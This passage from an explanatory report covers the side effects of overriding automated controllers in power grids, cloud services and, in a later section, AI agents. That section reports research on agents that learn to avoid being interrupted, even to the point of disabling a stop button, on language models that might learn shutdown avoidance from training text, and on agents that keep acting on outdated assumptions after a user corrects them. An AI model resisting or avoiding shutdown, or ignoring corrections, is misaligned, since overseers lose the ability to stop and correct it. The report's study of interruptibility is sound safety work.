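Customer-hours are also a crude measure of harm. An hour without power is much worse in freezing weather than in mild weather, and much worse again for someone who depends on an electric medical device. Operators should weight the harms accordingly when they write their plans, because they will have little time to do so during an emergency.

### When one operator benefits and another pays

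In the example above, the operator in region A gets all the benefit of switching and none of the harm, so switching always looks like a good idea if only A's customers count. But an operator is tempted not to shed load, because whoever cuts off customers takes the complaints while people elsewhere get most of the benefit. Operators left to decide alone will therefore probably switch too readily and shed load too reluctantly.

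One solution is to require the neighbours' consent. On the evening of 16 February 2021, MISO was short of power in its southern region and asked its neighbours to let it raise a limit on north-to-south transfers from 3,000 to 3,700 megawatts. They studied the request and refused, because the extra power would have overloaded their own lines. MISO then cut off 700 megawatts of demand from its own customers, so its region bore the effects of the shortage.

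Getting consent takes time, though. That request took about 20 minutes, and MISO had no time to make one that morning, when it lost an important line and cut the Southwest Power Pool's imports by about 4,300 megawatts. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid to the west, then had to cut off customers and reduced its exports to Texas by 150 megawatts. MISO's action stopped a dangerous overload, and FERC and NERC do not criticise it, but some of the harm fell on people in two other grids.

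For such emergencies, North American rules give the final decision to the reliability coordinator. This is sensible because the coordinator can see both the benefit and the harm, but only if it has a good view of the grid, which MISO lacked in 2003. For Europe, Bialek argues that separate operators should stay in charge but share real-time data and coordinate fully. This would stop short of the single European operator that Italian prime minister Romano Prodi called for after the 2006 disturbance.

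An intervention can be disputed even when the operator has a wider view. On 25 May 2025, MISO ordered two Louisiana utilities, Entergy and Cleco, to cut 600 megawatts of power to customers in and around New Orleans. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reports that about 100,000 customers lost power. In its resolution on the outage, *HR No. 257*, the Louisiana Legislature complains that Entergy had only three minutes' warning.

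MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to state regulators, says that losing one more large line could have overloaded another, and that cascading outages "may have resulted". But Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) says that MISO and Entergy had already agreed on a way to reroute the power. Just after midday, MISO had told Entergy that this would solve the problem without cutting off any customers. By the time MISO ordered Entergy to cut power, MISO's models showed that rerouting would not work, apparently because of voltage problems. Entergy's models, which covered a smaller area, still showed that it would. Entergy learned of the disagreement five minutes after the order, which it had to obey.

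MISO was probably right to trust the wider model, since RWE's narrower calculation had missed the danger in 2006. But no cascade followed in Louisiana, so the outcome doesn't show whether the cut was necessary, and both accounts come from companies defending their own conduct. Entergy rerouted the power that evening and says this helped avoid another cut the next day. It had already cut off customers before rerouting, however, so this doesn't show that rerouting would have been enough when MISO gave the order.

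The order was also hard to carry out. MISO asked for 500 megawatts from "the Slidell and New Orleans areas", but Entergy does not control the supply in Slidell. Entergy's staff first used a tool for switching off local circuits, which had cut only 75 megawatts after six minutes. They then opened breakers on the high-voltage grid. The overload fell below MISO's emergency threshold 33 minutes after the order. By then, Entergy had cut less than a third of what Ohio would have needed to cut in 2003.

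A coordinator may order too many cuts, because people would blame it for a regional blackout while the local utility has to face the customers it cuts off. Utilities are biased toward too few cuts and see less of the grid, so taking away the coordinator's authority would be a poor remedy. It would be better for an outside body to rerun both companies' models after each cut, using the data they had at the time. Over the years, this would also produce some of the missing evidence on how often interventions help.

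## Can the side effects of an override be calculated in advance?

Operators can mostly calculate an override's effects on power flows in advance. With a good model of their grid, they can work out in seconds where the power will go after a switching action, and in minutes whether the grid would then survive the loss of any one line or plant. Fast voltage changes and the responses of small generators, neighbouring companies and people are much harder to calculate. Researchers have also built simpler, more general models of how cascades spread. These help explain why some well-meant actions backfire, but operators can't use them to predict what a particular switching action will do at a given time.

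### Testing an action before taking it

Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, describe how North American control rooms check their grids and test remedies. With enough time, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Estimate the present state. Some meters are missing or wrong, so software looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings. It typically runs every 10 to 30 seconds, according to *Real-Time Grid Management*, a magazine article for the industry.
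2. Save a copy of that state, load it into a study program and make the proposed change there.
3. Calculate the new flows and voltages, and compare them with the limits.
4. Run the N-1 test on the changed grid, removing each important line, transformer and generator in turn. The list also includes some likely pairs, such as two lines on the same towers.
5. Send the plan to the reliability coordinator for approval.

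Operators often estimate the side effects of an override in their heads. In an example from a training simulator, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two each carry 70 percent of their limit. The operator reasons that losing another line would load the last one to 140 percent. The software calculates 134.8 percent, presumably because a little of the power would take other routes. Anderson and colleagues write that experienced operators can usually judge the direction of an effect, but that the size is very hard to estimate when the grid is in an unusual condition. The dispatchers at Landesbergen in 2006 misjudged even the direction.

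North American rules require an assessment of the grid every 30 minutes, and most companies run one every five minutes. A single run for the western grid can cover more than 9,000 possible failures. EPRI notes that the software can also start a run in response to an event on the grid.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Achievements*, a page about a US research project, reports that its software solved a million double failures on the western grid in half a minute, using 10,240 processor cores, or about 0.3 seconds per case on one core. At the same rate, 100 cores could test a proposed action against 9,000 single failures in about half a minute, less time than E.ON's dispatchers had between RWE's urgent call and the busbar coupling in 2006. Thinking of the action, entering it correctly and reading the results probably take longer today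 than the computation.

Sometimes the program finds no solution. This may mean that the voltage would collapse, or only that the model contains an error. The operator usually has to phone an engineer to find out which.

### What the calculation leaves out

The usual software calculates only the state in which the grid would settle, on the assumption that it gets there safely. But losing a large generator or an important link can start oscillations that disconnect more equipment before the grid settles. Other programs simulate the transition, but they need accurate models of each machine's behavior and often a very powerful computer, so control rooms use them much less.

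This limitation also means that the calculation misses some automatic protection. Many grids have schemes that disconnect equipment when the voltage or frequency stays beyond a threshold for a set time. If the voltage dips for long enough to trigger such a scheme and then recovers, the calculation shows only the recovered voltage. This is a particular problem for overrides, because a model has to include what an automated controller was doing to show what happens when somebody switches it off. The same would apply to stopping an AI agent.

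The software also generally stops at the first round of overloads. It flags a line that would carry 130 percent of its limit, but does not remove that line and recalculate the flows. The operator learns that a cascade could start, but not how likely it is or how far it would go, and the decision rule in the previous section depends on both.

Other gaps come from missing information:

- Neighbours' settings. E.ON's dispatchers did not know that RWE's relay on their shared line had a lower setting, so even a perfect calculation of the current would have looked reassuring next to the wrong limit.
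- Equipment that breaks the rules. Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, summarise recent papers for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. One of them found that Chile's grid behaved differently in the blackout of February 2025 from a simulated grid in which everyone met the mandatory requirements.
- Small generators. A control room often sees rooftop solar only as lower demand. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain-Portugal blackout* lists the behaviour of small generators and limited observability among the factors behind the voltage surge. One paper in the CIGRE survey estimates this hidden output from the installed capacity in each area and the output of large solar plants nearby.
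- Fast voltage changes. Spain's final voltage rise took 78 seconds to reach the level that plants must tolerate, so it could begin and end between two five-minute checks. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that there were too few fast sensors to reconstruct the preceding oscillations fully even afterwards.

A second failure can also happen before anyone has dealt with the first. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, generation fell unexpectedly in one part of the system, and overloads grew. An N-1 test covers the loss of the line but not that combination.

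People's reactions are probably the hardest part to include in the calculation. A power-flow calculation leaves out the neighbouring dispatcher who sees the same alarm and switches something else at the same moment. Markets consist mostly of such reactions. The firms that stopped trading in May 2010 were responding to prices and to fears about what others would do, and there is no equivalent of the power-flow equations for predicting those responses.

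Oliveira and colleagues conclude that operators can no longer rely on "N-1 plus experience" alone. They describe a method from Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid operator, that addresses some of the gaps. It estimates risk for the whole system by combining uncertainty about generation and demand, the probability of each failure, and a simulation of the cascade that might follow. This estimate is much closer to what the decision rule requires, although the probabilities of rare failures are bound to be rough.

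### When an extra line makes things worse

In 1968, Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow traffic. Similarly, adding or strengthening a line in a power grid can overload another line. Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this effect in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, using a small alternating-current laboratory grid with two real rotating machines and two electronic imitations. When they cut the reactance of one line from 0.25 to 0.01 ohms, the current fell on the adjoining line but rose on the line that was already the most heavily loaded. They did not push the grid to failure, because that would have destroyed the equipment.

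This happens because strengthening a line makes extra power circulate around a loop. This power adds to the load where it runs in the same direction as the existing flow and reduces the load where it runs against it. In the earlier example, the extra power ran forward along path P and back along path Q, so the load rose on P and fell on Q.

Schäfer and colleagues turned this into a quick test that needs only a map of the grid and the direction of the flows. The test finds the shortest loop through both the changed line and the busiest line, then checks which way the extra power would flow. They tried it on four kinds of simplified network, each with 200 random patterns of generation and demand. It identified 72 to 89 percent of the harmful upgrades and was wrong in about 3 to 11 percent of cases. It was inconclusive in the rest because different loops pointed in opposite directions. A control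 room with working software doesn't need this shortcut, but it might help a dispatcher who has seconds to decide, or an engineer who wants to understand the software's results.

The researchers also simulated Germany's high-voltage grid during an hour of very strong wind, using a detailed model with data from the regulator. Planned upgrades near Gütersloh relieved some lines owned by the grid company Amprion. But they increased the flow along the whole corridor from Landesbergen to the Ruhr, including lines that mostly belong to TenneT and that nobody planned to strengthen. A planned direct-current link from Emden to the Ruhr badly overloaded an older line into Emden unless engineers upgraded that line first. This second example is less comparable, because operators set the flow on a direct-current link, and the overload came from drawing so much power to one place.

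When Schäfer and colleagues doubled the capacity of each German line in turn, most changes on other lines were tiny. The larger changes reduced load about as often as they increased it. So the idea that strengthening the grid evens out the load, which E.ON's staff relied on in 2006, is a poor guide to what will happen on any one distant line. Schäfer and colleagues mention the Landesbergen coupling as a possible real case but did not simulate it.

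Switching off a well-chosen line can also reduce the load on others. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats this as a tool for running grids, which normally keep all their lines in service. But Oliveira and colleagues describe interviews with European grid operators that found many promising academic methods fail in practice because they ignore constraints such as the N-1 criterion, voltage limits and coordination with neighbours.

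Automation can hide the paradox too. *Curing Braess' Paradox by Secondary Control in Power Grids* (Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and colleagues, 2018) found that strong enough secondary control, which corrects imbalances between generation and demand, could remove the paradox in a small simulated grid. If real grids behave the same way, an operator who turned that control off could bring an overload back.

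### Giving up part of a network to save the rest

Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, studied an abstract counterpart of load shedding by simulating random networks of 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links. Every node sends one packet to every other node along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of packets passing through it, and the node fails if its load exceeds a fixed multiple of its original load.

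Motter removed the five busiest nodes. The packets took new routes, other nodes became overloaded and failed, and the process repeated until no overloads remained. When every node had 50 percent spare capacity, only about 6 percent of the network remained in one connected piece.

The defence was to remove more nodes deliberately, after the first failures but before the cascade could spread. The best ones to remove were those with little traffic passing through them, because they created more load for the network than they carried. With this defence, about 60 percent of the network survived. Removing overloaded links instead left about six times as much of the network intact as no defence.

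The cascade continues if too little of the network is removed, but removing too much causes nearly all the damage itself. Even at the best level of removal, the cuts and the remaining cascade together took out about 40 percent of the network.

This supports the general idea of cutting off some customers early, which operators in Ohio failed to do in 2003. But the model makes the decision far too easy. The defender knows at once which nodes have failed and can act before anything else happens, and losing a lightly used node is counted as no worse than losing any other. The model also assumes that flow takes the shortest route, which electricity doesn't, and its networks have extremely well-connected nodes that real grids lack. The jump from 6 to 60 percent is therefore not a forecast for any real grid.

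### Protecting one network at another's expense

Operators can also protect a grid by changing how strongly it connects to neighbouring grids. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a sandpile model. Grains of sand, representing load, fall on random nodes. A node that collects as many grains as it has links topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple the nodes it is linked to. A small fraction of the moving grains disappears, so the sand doesn't pile up forever.

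The main simulation used two random networks of 2,000 nodes each, with three links from every node to others in its own network. The researchers varied the number of links between the networks and dropped two million grains. Increasing the number of connecting links from about two to about 150 reduced by 70 percent the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network. Adding more links beyond that raised the chance again.

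The first links between the networks help because the other network absorbs some of the excess load, usually without sending it back. Further links make it easier for cascades to enter from outside. They also let the networks hold more load, which feeds larger cascades.

The number of connecting links that is best for one network is not best for both together. The largest cascades across the combined system grew slightly as the researchers added links. The additional load was mainly responsible, since the largest cascades did not grow significantly when the researchers moved existing links instead of adding new ones. The best number of connecting links also differed between unequal networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the weaker one did best with about 100 connecting links and the stronger one with about 600. The stronger network also sent larger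 cascades into the weaker one than it received, which gives each owner a reason to build more capacity than its neighbour.

Brummitt and colleagues repeated some of this on the maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. They tried none, eight and sixteen links, and the largest cascades in one of the grids shrank as the number rose. But as the researchers acknowledge, the sand in the model, unlike electricity, does not follow the laws that govern currents or flow from power plants to customers. The model also describes averages over many cascades, so it cannot be used to decide whether to open a particular connection during an emergency.

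Other models reach different conclusions about coupling because they assume different kinds of dependence. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) compares models of a power grid and the communication network that controls it. More coupling makes the combined system more robust if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails, but weaker if the station fails too. This distinction is close to the idea of a safe state, and engineers can find out which case applies to each station without a theory of networks.

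### Do the abstract models describe real blackouts?

The main criticism of these models is that they assume a failing part passes its load to its neighbours. On a real grid, the load moves to parallel paths, which may be far away, and a neighbouring node can end up with no flow. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They removed nodes from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared how many power plants the remaining nodes could still reach on the map with how large a blackout a power-flow simulation produced.

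The correlation between a failure's effect on the map and the size of the simulated blackout was only 0.48, so the map explained less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many failures that barely affected the map caused very large simulated blackouts. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72 percent of demand on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten that carried the least. Results from an earlier abstract model had suggested that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do more damage than attacks on heavily loaded ones.

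This is good evidence against using a map alone to choose which parts to disconnect or protect. But it compared two kinds of model, and the power-flow simulation was itself simplified. Hines and colleagues note that a perfect model would also include the operators trying to limit the damage.

Tests against real outages are rarer. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) modelled the grids of the United States and southern Canada, with about 100,000 lines, under 46 sets of conditions from 2008 to 2013. This time they calculated the power flows using a simplified version of the electrical laws. They removed three lines at random, let overloaded lines heat up and disconnect, and recalculated the flows after each loss.

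The researchers compared the results with 8,864 real line outages recorded by the Bonneville Power Administration in the north-west, which they grouped into 5,227 cascades. The simulated cascades had a similar distribution of sizes. Well under 1 percent of lines were vulnerable to overload under any one set of conditions. The same initial failure could do no damage under one set of conditions and cause a large cascade under another. This is a strong reason not to trust an action just because it worked last time.

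A simulator that gets the distribution right may still fail to predict a particular cascade. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) explains that complete records of blackouts are rare, partly because companies keep them confidential, so researchers can compare few simulators with a specific event. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) notes that real records also reflect every mechanism that played a part, whereas simulations include only some of the dozens of plausible ones. Yang and colleagues' model treats voltage as constant, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, however well it matched the overloads in the north-west.

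### Faster predictions and digital twins

Simulating a whole cascade takes longer than calculating one set of flows, so researchers are training neural networks to predict the result directly. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) presents a network that uses a given set of failures to estimate the probability that each line will disconnect and each node will lose power. The network can also predict the cascade round by round, and its design includes the laws that govern currents. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) addresses how a cascade would change after a given action, which is what an operator would want to know.

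In 2024, Anderson and colleagues found few, if any, machine-learning tools for N-1 analysis in control rooms. They explained that the layout of a grid keeps changing, which makes valid training data hard to create. Overrides make this worse because they often happen when the layout is unusual. Real cascades are also scarce, so a neural network trained on simulated ones will miss whatever the simulator left out. These tools seem most useful for quickly picking out a few dangerous cases, which slower software can then check properly.

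AI has made more progress with routine voltage control. Oliveira and colleagues describe a system in Japan's Nagano region that recommends settings to keep voltages within target ranges. In operation, it has significantly reduced how often reactors and other equipment have to switch.

A digital twin is a detailed simulation that engineers keep matched to a real system, ideally with live data. The German project LI-SA has built its grid stability software around one. The twin simulates fast electrical behaviour as well as settled flows, so it could cover some of what the usual N-1 software misses. The twin still needs accurate information about neighbours and small generators.

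In the UK, NATS is developing a digital twin of the country's en route airspace with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the twin's main purpose is to train and test AI agents for air traffic control, partly with an assessment modelled on the course for trainee controllers. In January 2026, running it alongside live traffic data was still only a plan. The twin gives a range of likely paths for each aircraft, which is useful because aircraft differ in how fast they climb and descend. Predicting a collision like the one over Überlingen would also require knowing whether the crew would obey the controller or TCAS.

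## What changes when the automated controller is an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often through other software. Stopping one can harm others for the same reasons as stopping an older controller, but it is harder to know in advance what else will stop, because an agent can take many more kinds of action than a relay or a route-setting program and may be halfway through a long task. In 2026, most documented AI for power grids, railways and air traffic still advises people or works in simulators, so the best evidence on stopping AI agents comes from theory, closed experiments and failures of ordinary cloud software.

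### Where AI acts and where it only advises

AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*. The project's progress report to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes three levels of control: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. The project builds and tests its agents in the simulators Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky, where it also introduces failures and cyberattacks to measure how well the agents recover.

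One result is AINETUS, an assistant that recommends actions for grid operators to assess. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use the software. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026) lists several learning agents and an alarm function in AINETUS. Researchers were still developing agents for the project's simulated grid in November 2026, when *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) appeared.

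US utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). Neither use involves live control. The US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

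In air traffic control, the most detailed public trials come from Project Bluebird, the British project behind the digital twin of UK airspace. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how controllers and instructors helped design the agents' training and assessment over a year of workshops. The agents failed their first test. According to an article from CANSO, an association of air traffic companies, the project attributes the failure to a lack of processing power rather than a flaw in the design. Even if that is right, an agent that can't keep up in real time isn't ready for live traffic. Aerospace America describes preparatory trials with historical flights and plans for live trials in 2026. The digital twin is already in live use, but only for choosing staff. NATS (2026) announced that it had used the twin to assess trainee controllers in autumn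 2025.

AI controls some infrastructure directly. For example, an agent runs the traffic signals at 62 junctions in Beijing. Trading programs have placed orders without human approval for many years, but firms keep their methods secret, so outsiders can rarely tell which firms now use AI agents.

### What is different about stopping an AI agent

A relay does little except disconnect a line, so engineers know what they lose when they turn it off. An AI agent might have been switching lines, changing power plant output and sending requests to a neighbouring company, in a combination nobody had planned. To work out the side effects of stopping it, an operator would need to know which of these actions were still under way.

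Suppose three identical lines carry 750 megawatts between two regions, 250 each, and each can safely carry 400. The grid meets the N-1 criterion, because losing one line would leave 375 on each of the others. An AI agent has to take one line out of service for repairs. It asks a scheduling program to hold the exchange between the regions at 400 megawatts, then opens the line. It has to renew the request every hour until the repair is finished.

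An operator stops the agent just after it opens the line. The agent's request for a lower exchange expires on the hour, and the scheduling program raises the exchange back to 750 megawatts. The two remaining lines now carry 375 megawatts each, which is within their limits, but if either were lost, the other would have to carry all 750. Stopping the agent before it started or after it finished would have done no harm. Stopping it mid-task ended the lower exchange that protected the remaining lines, because that protection lasted only while the agent kept renewing its request.

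*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an interruptible agent as one that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse at any point, and that cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Reversing an action can be especially hard. In the example, the operator could not simply reconnect the line once a repair crew had started work on it.

If an operator stops one of several agents that share a job, the others may all try to take over its work, or they may all withdraw, as trading firms did in the flash crash. Agents may also depend on the same AI model. On 27 February 2026, a faulty change to a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models use caused errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Products built on the models also failed, including Google's customer-support agent. A deliberate shutdown of a shared model would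 affect every agent that depends on it in much the same way.

AI agents can easily act faster than the people supervising them, though they are sometimes slower than older controllers. A language model may need several seconds or minutes to choose an action, whereas a relay can act in a fraction of a second. In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers had 26 minutes between RWE's telephone call about its limits and the alarm. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 156 actions in that time, and anyone who then took over would have to work out their combined effect.

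Operators who take over from an AI agent may be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned in 1983, and unable to see what the agent was about to do. British signallers also cannot see what automatic route setting will do next. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read", what it did or why. A language-model agent can at least describe its plan in words, but the description may be wrong or incomplete.

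### How one agent learns from interruptions

Some agents keep learning while they work, so stopping them can also change their later behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions earn the most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting a box earns 0.6 and fetching one earns 1, so the robot should fetch. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in. Ignoring walking time, fetching now earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

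The owner never wanted the robot to prefer sorting. An agent might learn to avoid interruptions in worse ways, such as disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, no matter how often people have interrupted it before.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Two common methods update their estimate of an action's value towards these targets:

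- Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a person stops the robot outside, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action available there, which was to fetch a box, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the person imposed. Q-learning's estimate of the value of going outside therefore stays close to 1, while Sarsa's falls towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses an action drawn from its own normal behaviour instead of the imposed one.

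The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and limited rewards. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, however long it runs. This conflicts with stopping it reliably, because a robot that people always stop in the rain never learns what else it could do there. The proof therefore lets the agent sometimes ignore the stop button while it is learning. One permitted probability of obeying is

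θ = 1 − c / log(t)

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores about 14 percent of stop commands after a thousand steps and still ignores 7 percent after a million. A smaller c makes this rarer, but the agent then learns more slowly about the situations in which people usually stop it. An agent that has finished learning can obey every time.

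Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. As they argue, the proof shows that a superintelligent agent wouldn't necessarily resist being switched off, but it doesn't show which real agents would resist.

### When several agents learn together

Making each agent safely interruptible on its own may not be enough when agents interact. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Adam sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car earns rewards for arriving quickly and loses a little for driving too close. It learns to follow closely because Adam then never brakes. If snow later makes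 braking necessary, Adam can still take control of his car but can't brake safely.

It is hard to say what the best behaviour for one agent is when the others keep changing theirs, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition of safety. The agents must keep exploring, and what each learns from a given step must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Whether this holds depends on what the agents can observe:

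| What each agent observes | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|
| The actions of all agents | Yes, if the learning rule does not itself depend on interruptions |
| Only its own actions | Not in general, even with such a rule |
| Its own actions, and a signal whenever anyone interrupts any agent | Yes, with such a rule, if every agent discards the interrupted steps |

Overriding one agent can mislead another that sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random a tenth of the time, so when the first agent plays 0, it matches 5 percent of the time. If operators then force the second agent to play 1 in 90 percent of the steps, the first agent matches only 0.5 percent of the time. It can't see the interruptions, so it learns to undervalue 0. Similarly, an agent that manages a power plant might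 learn not to rely on a neighbouring line because operators kept overriding the agent controlling that line.

Discarding the interrupted steps solves this only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on the step's outcome. If engineers discarded every step that ended in an overload, the remaining agents would learn that overloads never happen. The model avoids this problem because its interruptions depend on the situation before the agents act. Real operators often step in because they have just seen something go wrong, so engineers would have to choose carefully which steps to discard.

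### What this means for language-model agents

Both papers are about agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. Most of today's language-model agents learn mainly during training, not while they work, so stopping one does not by itself make it more likely to avoid a later stop. But developers may use records of interrupted tasks to train a later version, which could then learn to avoid being stopped.

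The proofs might not apply to that training, because they assume that an agent keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe. Developers commonly train language models with methods from that family. A language model can also learn about stop buttons from its training text, so it might act to avoid being stopped even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

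The theorems have a larger gap for coupled systems. They cover what agents learn from being stopped, but not what happens to everyone else when one stops. An agent can therefore be safely interruptible in this sense without having a safe state. For example, Bob's car could meet every condition and still hit Adam's when Adam brakes.

An AI agent may not handle a correction well. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six different models by giving them a long task, then adding to the request, changing it or withdrawing part of it. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new request. Further messages from the user generally helped, but not reliably. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models could behave unpredictably when interrupted or given new information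 while reasoning, and sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. Today's best models are newer than those in either study and may do better. If they don't, correcting an agent could sometimes be riskier than stopping it, because the agent would keep acting on outdated information about the system.

Neither study measured harm to third parties. The theorems, these experiments and the cloud failures below include no documented case in which stopping or correcting an AI agent harmed someone else. This is only weak evidence that stopping AI agents is safe, because few of them seem to control shared infrastructure yet and companies don't publish every incident.

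### Restarting too quickly at Google Cloud

Cloud computing companies automate much of their shared infrastructure and sometimes publish detailed accounts of how that automation fails. The two large failures of 2025 are good evidence of what can go wrong when many programs resume work at once. They involved ordinary software, so they provide little evidence about how AI agents behave.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full account of its failure on 12 June 2025. Google's Service Control program checks whether each customer request is allowed. It runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. That morning, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again.

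Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The faulty feature had its own off switch, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions began to recover. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and full recovery in one region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

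The program lacked a standard precaution, which is to wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Suppose 10,000 copies restart and each needs to read once from the database, which can handle 500 reads a second. If they all try in the same second, most fail, and if they retry immediately, the overload continues. If their requests were spread randomly over a minute, the database would receive about 167 a second, which it could easily handle.

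Using the off switch was clearly right, since the program would otherwise have kept crashing. The extra delay came from the way the programs restarted. The failure also took down Google's public status page, so the company didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers had also lost their own monitoring, because it ran on Google Cloud.

### Switching off automation at Amazon Web Services

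Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to override several automated controllers to recover from a failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program regularly writes plans for the addresses where other software can reach DynamoDB, and three independent copies of a second program apply those plans.

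One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply any new plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, which took more than two and a half hours.

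Restoring DynamoDB led to further trouble. A program that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, which it couldn't do during the failure. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to reconnect to a huge number of servers, but the attempts expired before it could finish, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this.

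| Time on 20 October (Pacific) | What engineers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 04:14 | Limited incoming work and restarted selected parts of the server manager | The queues cleared, and contact with all servers was back by 05:28 |
| 09:36 | Disabled automatic failover for load balancers, which spread requests across servers | Healthy capacity returned, and the connection errors stopped |
| 14:09 | Turned automatic failover back on | Normal operation |
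| After the failure | Disabled the DynamoDB address automation worldwide | AWS planned to fix the fault before turning it back on |

The automatic failover was removing working equipment, which took capacity away from customers who needed it. New servers were going into service before their network connections were ready, so they alternately failed and passed their health checks. Turning the failover off was a helpful override, because leaving it on would have prolonged the harm. The override was also narrow, since the load balancers kept running.

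Some of the measures did shift disruption onto customers. Many requests to start new servers failed while AWS was limiting incoming work, and it did not fully remove the limits until the afternoon. AWS also held back less urgent tasks in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. Both choices seem reasonable, because admitting all the work at once could have brought back the overload.

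The failure also left tasks half finished. In Redshift, a data-analysis service, automation had begun replacing some of the servers customers were using, but the replacements could not start. The affected databases were stuck partway through the change and could not process queries. AWS finished restoring them at 04:05 on 21 October, almost 14 hours after it considered the main event over.

Restarts overloaded a database at Google but cleared the queues at AWS, probably because AWS limited new work first and restarted only selected machines. Both companies wrote their own accounts and had reasons to present their engineers well, though both admit basic gaps in preparation. AI agents that restart together and work through a backlog could cause an overload like Google's.

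### When the automation blocks the override

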